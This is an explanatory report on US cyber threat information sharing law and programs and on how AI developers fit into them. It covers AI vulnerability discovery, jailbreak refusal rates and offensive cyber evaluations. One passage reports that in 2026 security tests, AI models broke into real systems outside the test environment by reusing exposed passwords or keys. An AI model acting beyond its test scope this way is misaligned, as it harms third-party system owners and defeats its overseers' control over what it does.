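# US cybersecurity information sharing between companies and government, and whether it can extend to AI developers

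## What cyber threat information is and what AI developers know

In cybersecurity information sharing, companies and government agencies tell one another about attacks on computer systems, the weaknesses attackers use and ways to stop them. Sharing is mostly voluntary in the United States. A bank that finds malicious software on its network may pass the details to other banks, an industry group or a federal agency, under legal protections that Congress first granted in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act).

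Cybersecurity information sharing developed around banks, telephone networks and power grids. Companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (here called AI developers), joined late. They hold much of the same information as other technology firms, but also some that has no established place in the sharing system, such as what an unreleased model can do to a company's network.

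### Indicators, vulnerabilities and incidents

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls. An attacker could remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. An incident is an event that harms a system or puts it in immediate danger, such as an attacker using that flaw to take down a hospital's firewall. An indicator is evidence that other defenders can look for, such as the internet address the hospital attack came from.

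US law defines a "cyber threat indicator" more broadly than engineers usually do. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) includes information needed to describe or identify any item on a list that includes vulnerabilities, methods of defeating a security control and the harm an incident causes. A separate term, "defensive measure", covers actions, devices and techniques that detect, prevent or reduce a threat. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives examples of indicators in the narrower sense: a suspicious domain name, the hash (a digital fingerprint) of a malicious file and the subject line of a malicious email. Software can check for these without a person having to understand the attack, so they are well suited to automated exchange.

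Companies share threat information mainly in the hope that others will do the same. Johnson and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from the security specialist Tony Sager, write that sharing allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention". Firms in one industry tend to face the same attackers using the same methods, and scraps of evidence that mean little to one firm can reveal a campaign once several firms compare them. Sharing also forces attackers to buy or build new tools once defenders recognize the old ones.

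Some of that benefit goes to firms that never share anything, while the firm that shares bears the risks. The logs it shares may reveal how it defends itself. A careless disclosure can bring legal action or damage its reputation, so company lawyers often limit what it shares. Anonymous sharing lowers the risk, but recipients then have less reason to trust the information and cannot tell whether two reports come from independent sources.

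### The agencies and the growth of the voluntary model

Five federal bodies matter most here. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure. It also houses the center that is, by law, a federal civilian interface for exchanging threat information. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects classified and military systems. Its Artificial Intelligence Security Center has written guidance with CISA on deploying AI systems safely. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates computer crime and foreign spying inside the country. The Treasury is the lead agency for financial sector security. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests AI models by agreement with their developers.

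The arrangement between these agencies and industry dates to May 22, 1998, when the Clinton administration issued *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998) on critical infrastructure, meaning the power, banking, telephone and other systems the economy depends on. According to a summary from the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs, an FBI unit would assess threats and lead the response to them. Officials would also encourage industry to create an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, to collect companies' reports and pass them to other companies and the FBI unit. The ISAC would be a private body and, according to NSTAC, the president's telecommunications advisory committee, would "sanitize" the reports before passing them on.

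Industry built several centers for sharing security information instead of one. The telephone companies had theirs in early 2000. According to Nextgov's *IT firms join to share security information* (2001), nineteen information technology companies formed the fourth in January 2001, and members of Congress were already working on a bill to make companies more comfortable sharing sensitive and often proprietary material. That June the Congressional Research Service (2001), which advises Congress, still listed the private sector's ability and willingness to share as open issues, along with the privacy consequences of any federal monitoring of privately run systems.

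Both worries remained fourteen years later, when Congress passed the 2015 Act. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) says that privacy was a primary concern in the debate and that the Senate committee behind the bill wanted a voluntary program. Homeland Security was already developing an automated feed under older powers. Congress mainly added legal protection for the companies, along with a requirement to remove personal information. It assumed that companies had been withholding information because they feared legal and regulatory trouble, and that they would share more once that fear eased.

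### Five kinds of information

An AI developer is a technology company with valuable secrets, and it has information about who is attacking it. Suppose a stranger emails its researchers an infected attachment to try to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The sender's address and the attachment's hash are ordinary threat indicators, and they could be useful to rival developers the same day.

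A developer also learns how people misuse its models. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in attacks that use AI since September 2026. The agency attributed much of the increase in the speed of attacks, and the drop in their cost, to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or with illegal resellers of access to AI services. The developer's staff may be able to spot a reseller's traffic because it runs through the developer's servers, but they can't see an attacker using an open model on the attacker's own hardware, so developers' knowledge of misuse is always partial.

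AI developers also know about flaws that their models find in other people's software. By the time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. Anthropic reported the FFmpeg and Linux flaws to the software's maintainers, who fixed them. For many of the others, it published only a cryptographic hash, which lets it prove later what it knew without revealing the details to attackers.

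Developers also have a different kind of information, about flaws in their own models. The best known are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model declined 91.5% of cyber-related jailbreak attempts in the company's tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SecurityWeek. The newer model still did not decline about one attempt in twelve. Knowing which attempts those were is as valuable to attackers as it is to other developers who want to try the same wording on their own models.

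Finally, AI developers know about the capabilities and behavior of models that the public cannot yet use. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and build working attacks on many hardened, real-world critical systems, using flaws unknown to the software's makers and with no human help. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in security tests that summer, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into real systems outside the test, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Such an incident is an ordinary break-in for the system's owner, but the developer also learns from it how its model behaves.

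Existing programs cover attacks on a developer, misuse by hackers and flaws in other software, because Congress and the agencies built them around attackers and the weaknesses that attackers use. But the legal definition of a cybersecurity threat leaves out conduct that only violates a consumer's terms of service, so it excludes some misuse of chatbots.

Jailbreaks are harder to classify. One might count as a vulnerability, since the U.S. Code defines the term to include any attribute of software that could help to defeat a security control. A model's capabilities fit no obvious category. The law defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system, and the ability to break into a network is not an action. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2015 Act does not specifically address artificial intelligence. CISA does invite AI developers to share AI-related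 cybersecurity information voluntarily, and its *Artificial Intelligence* page lists a playbook on how to do so. But the debate over AI risk is largely about whether safeguards hold and what the next model will be able to do, and these subjects fit the sharing programs least well.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in widely used software, and said it did not plan to release it generally. The company itself decided who would get early access, and gave it to launch partners including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It also said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

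Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested the model soon afterwards. One test, The Last Ones, simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network that the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network was weakly defended and nobody was watching for intruders, so the institute drew no conclusion about whether the model could beat a well-defended one.

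Some people thought the alarm was excessive. One of their arguments was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and GPT-5.5's launch had brought no catastrophe. Epoch AI, a research group, described this argument in a June review of the public evidence. Epoch itself thought the jump in the ability to exploit flaws was real, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

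The institute's next major result, on December 1, went much further. The institute had spent five months building a tougher practice network, or range, called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC had reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help on every completed run (12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The institute also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its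 ranges before.

For the test, the institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network had automated defenses but no security team responding to alarms, so the test did not show whether the models could escape notice. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, roughly that of an attacker who already has a foothold, although the models had no login credentials or internet connection. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users.

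Outside testing also points to a limit. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top "Elite" class. Even so, less than eight months passed between the announcement of a model that beat a weak network three times in ten and the announcement of one that beats a hardened network every time, for less than the price of a plane ticket. The National Cyber Security Centre titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

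The dates matter for information sharing as much as the scores do. From November 10 to 13, the institute tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on November 17 and launched it with tighter safeguards than earlier models had. The public read about Zero Energy two weeks later. A feed of addresses and file hashes could not have conveyed what the institute learned, because the institute had to run the model to learn it.

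### Voluntary sharing, reporting duties and mandatory review

This kind of knowledge can reach a government in several ways, which differ in who decides whether it is shared. When sharing is voluntary, the company decides what to send, when and to whom, and it can stop. Sharing under the 2015 Act is voluntary, as is the framework that a June 2026 executive order created for government access to unreleased models.

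An incident reporting duty removes part of that choice. A company must tell an authority within a set time if it suffers an event that lawmakers or regulators have defined in advance. The Congressional Research Service contrasts the 2015 Act with a 2022 law that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents and ransom payments. Under the Act, companies and government agencies continually share information with one another, which may prevent an attack, while reports under the 2022 law are occasional and go only from companies to the government after an incident. The break-in at Zero Energy would not count as an incident, because it happened inside a simulation with the owner's consent. The summer's evaluations, in which models got into real systems, come much closer to counting.

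Mandatory review starts earlier and gives an authority more power. The authority examines a model or its developer with or without the developer's consent, and can delay or block a release or training run based on what it finds. Under such a regime, an authority with the power to hold back GPT-6.2 Astra would have had the Zero Energy results before November 17.

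## The legal protections for companies that share

The 2015 Act protects companies from most of the legal trouble that sharing could cause when they share certain technical information for a defensive purpose and leave out unnecessary personal details. Sharing outside those limits is not necessarily illegal, but the Act does not protect it. Lawyers often call the law "CISA 2015", which is easy to confuse with CISA, the agency that receives much of the information.

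### What companies can share

The Act covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. An indicator, as the U.S. Code defines it, is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of these:

- malicious reconnaissance, such as odd traffic that appears to come from someone probing a network for technical details
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a vulnerability, or unusual activity that suggests one exists
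- a method of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker past a security control
- malicious command and control, meaning a method of identifying, entering or using someone else's system remotely without permission
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of stolen data
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it
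- any combination of these

The word "necessary" narrows the list. According to the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), the full contents of a hacked computer's hard drive may fall outside the Act, because much of the drive probably has nothing to do with the attack, but indicators extracted from it do qualify. A newspaper under a flood of junk traffic could share the addresses sending it. An engineering firm could describe the types of design files that thieves took, to warn firms with similar files. Background information can also qualify if people need it to understand the attack, such as how an industrial system normally runs. The guidance has no legal force, so a judge could read the Act differently.

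Several items on the list depend on what counts as a cybersecurity threat. An action qualifies if it may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or its data. The definition excludes speech that the First Amendment protects and actions that "solely" break consumer terms of service. Many services forbid hacking in their terms, but an attack that breaks those terms still counts as a threat because it does more than break them.

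A defensive measure can target a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. Examples include a firewall rule that blocks one type of malicious traffic and a signature, which is a pattern that lets security software recognize a particular phishing campaign. A measure does not count if it destroys, disables, substantially harms or breaks into someone else's system without consent, so the Act does not protect a company that hacks back against its attacker.

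### Permission to monitor, defend and share

The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* allows a private company to monitor its own systems, run defensive measures on them, and share or receive indicators and defensive measures. With written consent, the company may also monitor and defend another organization's systems, which is how a security contractor works under the Act. These activities must serve a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting a system or its data from a threat or vulnerability.

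Each permission applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Without that phrase, a company would have to check a range of privacy laws before reading the traffic on its network or passing on a suspicious message. One of these, the Stored Communications Act, limits when providers of email and similar services may disclose their customers' messages and records. The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* also overrides state laws that restrict the activities the 2015 Act authorizes. But it leaves contracts in force, including terms of service, so a company still has to consider any promise of confidentiality it has made to a customer.

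The recipient can be a federal agency, a state or local government, a company, a nonprofit group or an individual. It cannot be a foreign power, a term the Act takes from a surveillance law that defines it to include foreign governments. The Act therefore does not cover threat information that OpenAI sends to Britain's AI Security Institute, although other law may well allow OpenAI to send it.

### The protections

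A customer whose data appears in a threat report might sue the company that shared it. Under the U.S. Code, "no cause of action shall lie or be maintained in any court" against a private entity for monitoring or sharing that follows the Act's rules, and a judge must promptly dismiss any such suit. This immunity also covers receiving information. The Act permits companies to run defensive measures, such as firewall rules, but does not give them the same immunity for doing so. If a new firewall rule cuts off an innocent customer, the company has no guarantee that a judge will dismiss the customer's claim.

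Competitors that share information also risk being suspected of collusion. The Act exempts them from federal antitrust law, and from state antitrust law that is consistent with it, when they exchange indicators or defensive measures or help one another prevent, investigate or contain an attack. For example, one bank can send its analysts to help another during a break-in. The exemption does not cover fixing prices, dividing up markets, organizing boycotts, or exchanging customer lists, costs or future business plans.

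The antitrust risk was probably small even before 2015. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice note that antitrust officials reviewed a proposed sharing program in 2000. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated again that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But that statement was only the two agencies' reading of the law and could not stop a private party from suing, so cautious lawyers still had reason to worry until the 2015 exemption.

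Companies also feared that sharing information would make their break-ins public, because anyone, including a journalist or a competitor, can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. Indicators and defensive measures that a company shares under the 2015 Act are exempt, and officials have no discretion to release them. The shared information is also exempt from state and local public-records laws. A court can still order disclosure in a criminal case if another law requires it.

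After a break-in, a company's lawyers often direct the investigation, partly so that legal privilege keeps their communications with the company confidential if someone later sues. Showing such material to outsiders can waive the privilege, and revealing a trade secret can end its legal protection. Under the Act, a company that gives indicators or defensive measures to the federal government does not waive privilege or trade secret protection. The company can also label the material as its own commercial, financial and proprietary information. The waiver clause covers only what goes to the federal government, so a bank that sends the same analysis to a rival bank has to rely on ordinary privilege law.

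Companies also worried that a warning they shared with one agency would lead to an enforcement case at another. The Act therefore forbids federal, state, tribal and local governments from using shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement actions. Regulators with authority over cybersecurity may still use the information when they write new rules for information systems. The drafters in Congress saw this as a narrow exception, meant to let regulators understand the threats facing their industries. A related clause lifts the limits on private contact with officials who are deciding a matter, so a company can send a warning to an agency even while that agency is writing a rule that affects the company.

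The word "lawful" means that the ban does not cover a company's illegal conduct. Federal agencies may also use shared information to respond to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, to protect children from serious threats, and to prosecute fraud, identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, criticized this list because it lets the government use information from a cybersecurity program for other purposes, which the text does allow. However, the Congressional Research Service reports that recent inspector general reviews found no cases of companies or agencies sharing personal information in violation of the Act.

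### The conditions

To get these protections, a company must share the right kind of information for a cybersecurity purpose. It must also protect what it sends and receives from unauthorized access, and follow any lawful restrictions the sender places on the information, such as a ban on sharing it further.

The most detailed condition concerns personal information. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information that it knows is personal to a specific individual or identifies one, unless the information is directly related to a cybersecurity threat. It can do this by hand or with software designed for the purpose. Because the requirement covers only what the company knows when it shares, the company keeps its protection if it shares a name that nobody noticed.

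Under this test, a company can usually share a phishing email's sender address, subject line, malicious link and infected attachment, even though some of these may identify a person. It usually has to remove the recipients' names. Other companies can often learn enough about who the attackers are targeting from a general description such as "senior management". But if criminals take over an employee's account at a large corporation and use it to send phishing emails, the corporation may share the exact address, because other companies cannot block its whole domain without losing a great deal of genuine mail.

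The guidance tells companies to look out for health records, personnel files, bank statements and school transcripts, which are seldom relevant to identifying a threat. The removal rule expressly applies only to indicators, but the guidance encourages companies to treat defensive measures the same way, since a defensive measure can contain an indicator.

The last condition for immunity from lawsuits is that a company sharing information with the federal government must use the Department of Homeland Security's system. CISA operates the system and accepts submissions by automated feed, web form and email. There are two exceptions. A company that has already shared an indicator may discuss it with a federal agency to describe the threat or develop a defense. A regulated company may also communicate with its own federal regulator about a threat. In both cases, the immunity covers only the indicators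 and defensive measures shared, and the other conditions still apply.

The route gave companies a civilian agency to share with, the Department of Homeland Security. The president can designate another agency to run a second system, but the law rules out the Department of Defense, specifically including the NSA. The military still receives information, because Homeland Security must automatically pass what arrives through its real-time system to the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

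### A bank and a malicious server

Suppose a bank finds malicious software on an employee's laptop. The program contacts a server for instructions every hour, and the bank wants to share the server's internet address so that others can block it.

The address qualifies as an indicator because it identifies a command-and-control server, and the government's guidance gives nearly the same example. Sharing it to help others protect their networks is a cybersecurity purpose. The log that recorded the address also contains the employee's name and the account numbers of two customers whose files were open at the time. The bank deletes these details because nobody needs them to block the server. It keeps the malicious program's hash, which will help other banks find the program on their own machines, and does not send a copy of the whole laptop.

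If the bank reports the threat through CISA's web form, it gets immunity from lawsuits, along with the protections on public records, privilege and regulatory use. If it emails an FBI agent instead, it gets the other protections but not the immunity, even if the agent immediately forwards the email to Homeland Security. The immunity does apply if the bank tells its own federal banking regulator about the threat.

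The bank can also send the address to a rival bank or a private ISAC without using the government's system. The immunity and the antitrust exemption both apply to sharing between private parties. If the bank adds a note about which business customers it plans to drop next year, the Act does not protect that part of the message.

The choice of route hardly matters when the bank shares only a server address, because it is hard to imagine who would sue over one. It matters more when the bank sends whole phishing emails or describes stolen customer files. The Act also protects this kind of sharing, but sharing such material is riskier, and the bank's lawyers will want to know exactly which inbox will receive it.

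### No duty to share or to act

The Act does not require companies to share information or make them liable for declining. The government may not use the Act to demand information, and agencies may not require a company to send them threat indicators as a condition of receiving the agencies' own threat information, a grant, or a contract. This protects companies from pressure, but it also means the government can't withhold its own information to make free riders contribute. A company that contributes gains no right to receive similar information in return.

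The rival bank that received the address has no duty under the 2015 Act to block it or warn anyone else. If it ignores the warning and criminals break in through the same server, its customers can't sue it under the Act. They might still argue that another law required it to take reasonable care, since the Act doesn't change other laws.

Using CISA's web form also does not fulfill a company's duty to report incidents to its regulators. A bank that reports a serious incident through the form may have to report it again to a regulator that requires notice. The Act made it safer for companies to tell the government about attacks, but it gave the government no way to find out about attacks that companies chose not to disclose.

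### Lapses and renewals

Congress originally set the Act to expire on September 30, 2025, just under ten years after it became law. That month the House passed a temporary spending bill that would have renewed the Act, but the Senate did not, and the Act lapsed. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) told the law firm's clients that they could still share information, but that the Act's protections would not apply to anything shared after that date. Information shared earlier stayed protected. For new sharing, it suggested consulting the 2014 antitrust statement and a Justice Department paper on the Stored Communications Act.

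By mid-November, Congress had revived the Act until January 30, 2026, as part of another temporary spending law, according to the Congressional Research Service. President Trump signed the next renewal on February 3, four days after that extension expired. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that this renewal ran to September 30, 2026, and applied retroactively from the original expiry, so it covered what companies had shared during the gaps. A company deciding in October 2025 whether to send a warning could not count on a retroactive renewal.

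Congress approved the next extension early, in a spending bill that moved the Act's expiry to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The Senate passed the bill on August 8, and the House followed by 370 votes to 48, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*.

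Without new legislation, the protections will lapse again at the end of December 11. On December 8, the House Appropriations Committee released another temporary spending bill (*Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026). Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) reports that the bill would fund most of the government through March 19, 2027, and extend the 2015 Act. Congress has set previous extensions to end on the same date as the funding. If it does so again, the protections would next expire on March 19.

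### The dispute over a ten-year renewal

A long renewal has support in both parties. In 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a bill by its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, to extend the Act through 2035 with some changes. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, has two bipartisan bills that would extend it through fiscal year 2035, one of them without changes. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a renewal of several years. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress in November 2026 to include an extension through 2035 in the annual defense bill.

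The obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Paul said he would support a long renewal if it included his amendment on free speech. The amendment would "prevent the government from trying to restrict speech", for example by sending FBI agents to threaten Twitter or Facebook. Paul is angry about CISA's efforts under the Biden administration to influence how social media companies handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Peters replied that Paul has not let any long-term extension advance, and accused him of confusing the Act with the agency.

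The text of the Act favors Peters's argument. The Act gives no agency power over what social media companies publish, and its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes speech protected by the First Amendment. But even if the Act is not at fault, Paul, as committee chairman, can hold back a renewal that other senators badly want in order to win something else in exchange.

That leverage is about to weaken, because Democrats take control of the Senate in January and the committee's likely leader, Maggie Hassan, co-sponsored Peters's bill for an unchanged ten-year extension. Peters is retiring.

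The main argument for a ten-year renewal is that sharing takes investment. A company has to buy software, train staff and have lawyers approve the arrangement, and is less likely to do so if the legal protection might disappear in a few months. The Congressional Research Service makes a similar point about certainty, but adds that a shorter renewal would let Congress watch how the Act works alongside newer laws, such as the 2022 law on incident reporting. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, wants a medium-term renewal of the existing text. That would give Congress time to update the Act for AI, although Daniel thinks the current definitions could already cover much of what is needed.

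Wiley Rein's lawyers argue for a long renewal by writing that the Act enabled a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into US telephone networks. They quote an FBI official, Brett Leatherman, in support. But in the quoted remark, Leatherman credits phone companies for inviting FBI technical teams in to help them, and he does not mention the Act. He was also speaking on October 16, 2025, during the Act's first lapse. The quotation does not show that the Act contributed to the response, though the Act may well have made those companies' lawyers more comfortable.

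### Whether the lapses changed what companies did

The Congressional Research Service warned that companies might share less if the Act expired, and that the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse" without the Act's explicit permissions. No such collapse seems to have occurred. Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in information sharing without a long-term extension, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share, or existing ones from sharing more.

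Daniel is only one witness, but he is well placed, and because he supports renewal, he had reason to report worse damage if he had seen it. His members already had working arrangements and trusted contacts before the Act lapsed, and the lapses were short enough for many companies to wait them out. A gap of a year or more, with no prospect of renewal, would be a harsher test. Hesitation among newcomers is also hard to measure, because a company that never starts sharing doesn't cause a drop in the figures. AI developers would be more likely to hesitate than banks that have shared for twenty years.

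A drop in information sharing would not settle the question either. Daniel says that CISA has been sending fewer alerts, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology now adds context to only some of the vulnerabilities it catalogs. He blames both on cuts to federal staff and budgets, which a ten-year renewal would not reverse.

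## Automated feeds and closed government channels

CISA's web form works for reporting a single attack, but a company that detects thousands of malicious addresses a day needs software to send them. CISA opened Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) for this purpose in 2016. AIS is free, voluntary and limited to unclassified information. The NSA, the Defense Department and the FBI run separate channels where companies they have vetted can learn more about who is attacking them and how.

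### How Automated Indicator Sharing works

Suppose the bank that found a malicious server wants to share the server's address through AIS. Its software writes a short record in a standard format called STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). The record contains an identifier, a pattern to look for (any connection to that address) and the date from which the pattern is valid. The bank can include its level of confidence. Because every sender uses the same fields, a recipient's software can read the record without an analyst retyping anything. STIX can also describe a vulnerability, an attacker's usual techniques or a recommended response.

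A second standard, TAXII, defines how computers exchange the records. According to CISA's *How Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Works*, CISA runs a central server and each participant runs a client program, which it can build or buy. The client sends the bank's records to the server and collects records from other participants, including federal agencies, state and local governments, companies, industry groups and foreign partners. To join, a company signs CISA's terms of use and connects its client.

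The server keeps three collections of records: one for federal agencies, one open to all participants, and one for companies and other non-federal bodies that sign an additional agreement with CISA. CISA's *How to share Cyber Threat Information through AIS* says the agency removes the sender's name by default before passing a record on.

Records also carry markings that limit further sharing, provided recipients respect them. AIS uses the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of color labels common among security teams. Red restricts information to named recipients, amber to the recipient's organization and sometimes its clients, and green to the wider security community, while clear sets no limit.

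Before CISA passes a record on, software checks it for possible personal information and sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer. CISA officials told government auditors that all the personal information the agency's privacy office found in a review of AIS was directly related to a threat, as the Act requires.

Many recipients then load the records into a threat intelligence platform, a database for sorting indicators, and send a selection to firewalls and other security tools. They don't send everything because some of these tools can hold only a limited number of indicators, and a wrong one can block innocent traffic. CISA therefore gives each record a score reflecting its opinion of the information and publishes guides to scoring and filtering. Recipients have told the agency that the number of indicators is less of a problem than finding the ones relevant to their industry.

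### What the audits found

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general has audited the program every two years or so. DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these totals:

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1,732,389 |
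| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10,281,582 |

Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* describes an audit of 2019 and 2020. The audit found that the system had gained participants and carried far more information, but that the quality of the information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats".

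The collapse in 2022 came mostly from the loss of one contributor, a federal agency that had supplied about nine million records. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agency stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system into AIS. The federal collection shrank by 99%. The same audit faulted CISA for not working out what the program cost, and FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the audit also blamed a lack of outreach to participants.

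The recovery in 2024 also depended on a single contributor, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March and began passing on indicators from its customers. It supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. The yearly total adds the collections together, so it counts a record twice if the record appears in both. Without the platform's contributions, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, not much higher than the year before.

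The number of participants is therefore a better measure of how well the program is working, and it fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The DHS Office of Inspector General again criticized CISA's recruiting. CISA officials described other barriers, including security products that do not fully support the latest versions of STIX and TAXII, and federal agencies that prefer to share only with one another. Some agencies said they had nothing unique to contribute.

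The number of indicators shared through AIS does not show whether it stops attacks. The auditors asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied, all private organizations. Those they interviewed called the program useful, but organizations that answer a survey about a free service are probably the ones that like it. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or more than $110,000 a year for each participant in 2024. That could be cheap if the feed prevents even a few serious break-ins.

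CISA told the auditors it had no immediate plans to close AIS, even if the 2015 Act expired. It agreed to study the program's costs and benefits by June 30, 2026. It also planned to fold AIS into a broader platform, Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services, which would also connect to commercial threat feeds. In October 2026 CISA set out a yearlong review of its capabilities as it rebuilds after staffing cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

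*America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that critics have used design flaws in AIS to attack the whole 2015 Act, the law behind the program. That criticism goes too far, because the Act also protects companies that share information directly with one another, and the AIS figures do not include those exchanges.

### The NSA's collaboration center

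CISA ran its own classified channel until December 2023. That year it shared 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures with a small number of critical infrastructure companies. It closed the channel after deciding that the successes didn't justify the technology and staff time that classified indicators required. Other agencies still share sensitive information, mostly with defense contractors.

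The NSA knows a great deal about foreign hackers but sees little of what they do inside American companies. Bailey Bickley, who leads its work defending contractors, said in a ClearanceJobs interview that the agency "rightly" lacks visibility into domestic networks. In 2020 the NSA set up its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, through which companies can share some of the information the agency lacks.

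Any company with a Defense Department contract, or access to the department's non-public information, can use the center's security services. The best known is a filter for internet lookups, the requests a computer makes to find a website's address. The service checks each lookup against commercial lists of malicious sites and one from the NSA, and blocks any that match. In return, the NSA gets data on the lookups, which its analysts study for signs of foreign hackers targeting contractors. The service handled 70 million lookups a day in May 2024, according to NSA (2024).

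The center also scans contractors' internet-facing systems for weaknesses, runs automated test attacks on their internal networks and sends them nonpublic threat information. Contractors can ask NSA analysts questions. The agency's annual review, NSA (2024), reports more than 1,300 industry partners and about 35,000 exchanges between analysts in fiscal 2024. In one case, tips from companies led the NSA to hackers who were probing contractors' networks for a known flaw, and the agency warned the contractors before anyone detected a break-in.

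The review also gives a rare measure of what the government's information adds. For a group of more than 20 companies that supply US European Command, the program blocked over 3.4 million threats, 3.2 million of them using NSA indicators. This suggests that the agency knows about many malicious sites that commercial lists miss. But the NSA produced these figures itself, and one infected laptop that tries to contact the same server every hour could account for thousands of blocks.

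The center's exchanges with companies rest on a 2019 defense law and a 2020 delegation of authority within the Defense Department, so a lapse of the 2015 Act would not by itself close the center.

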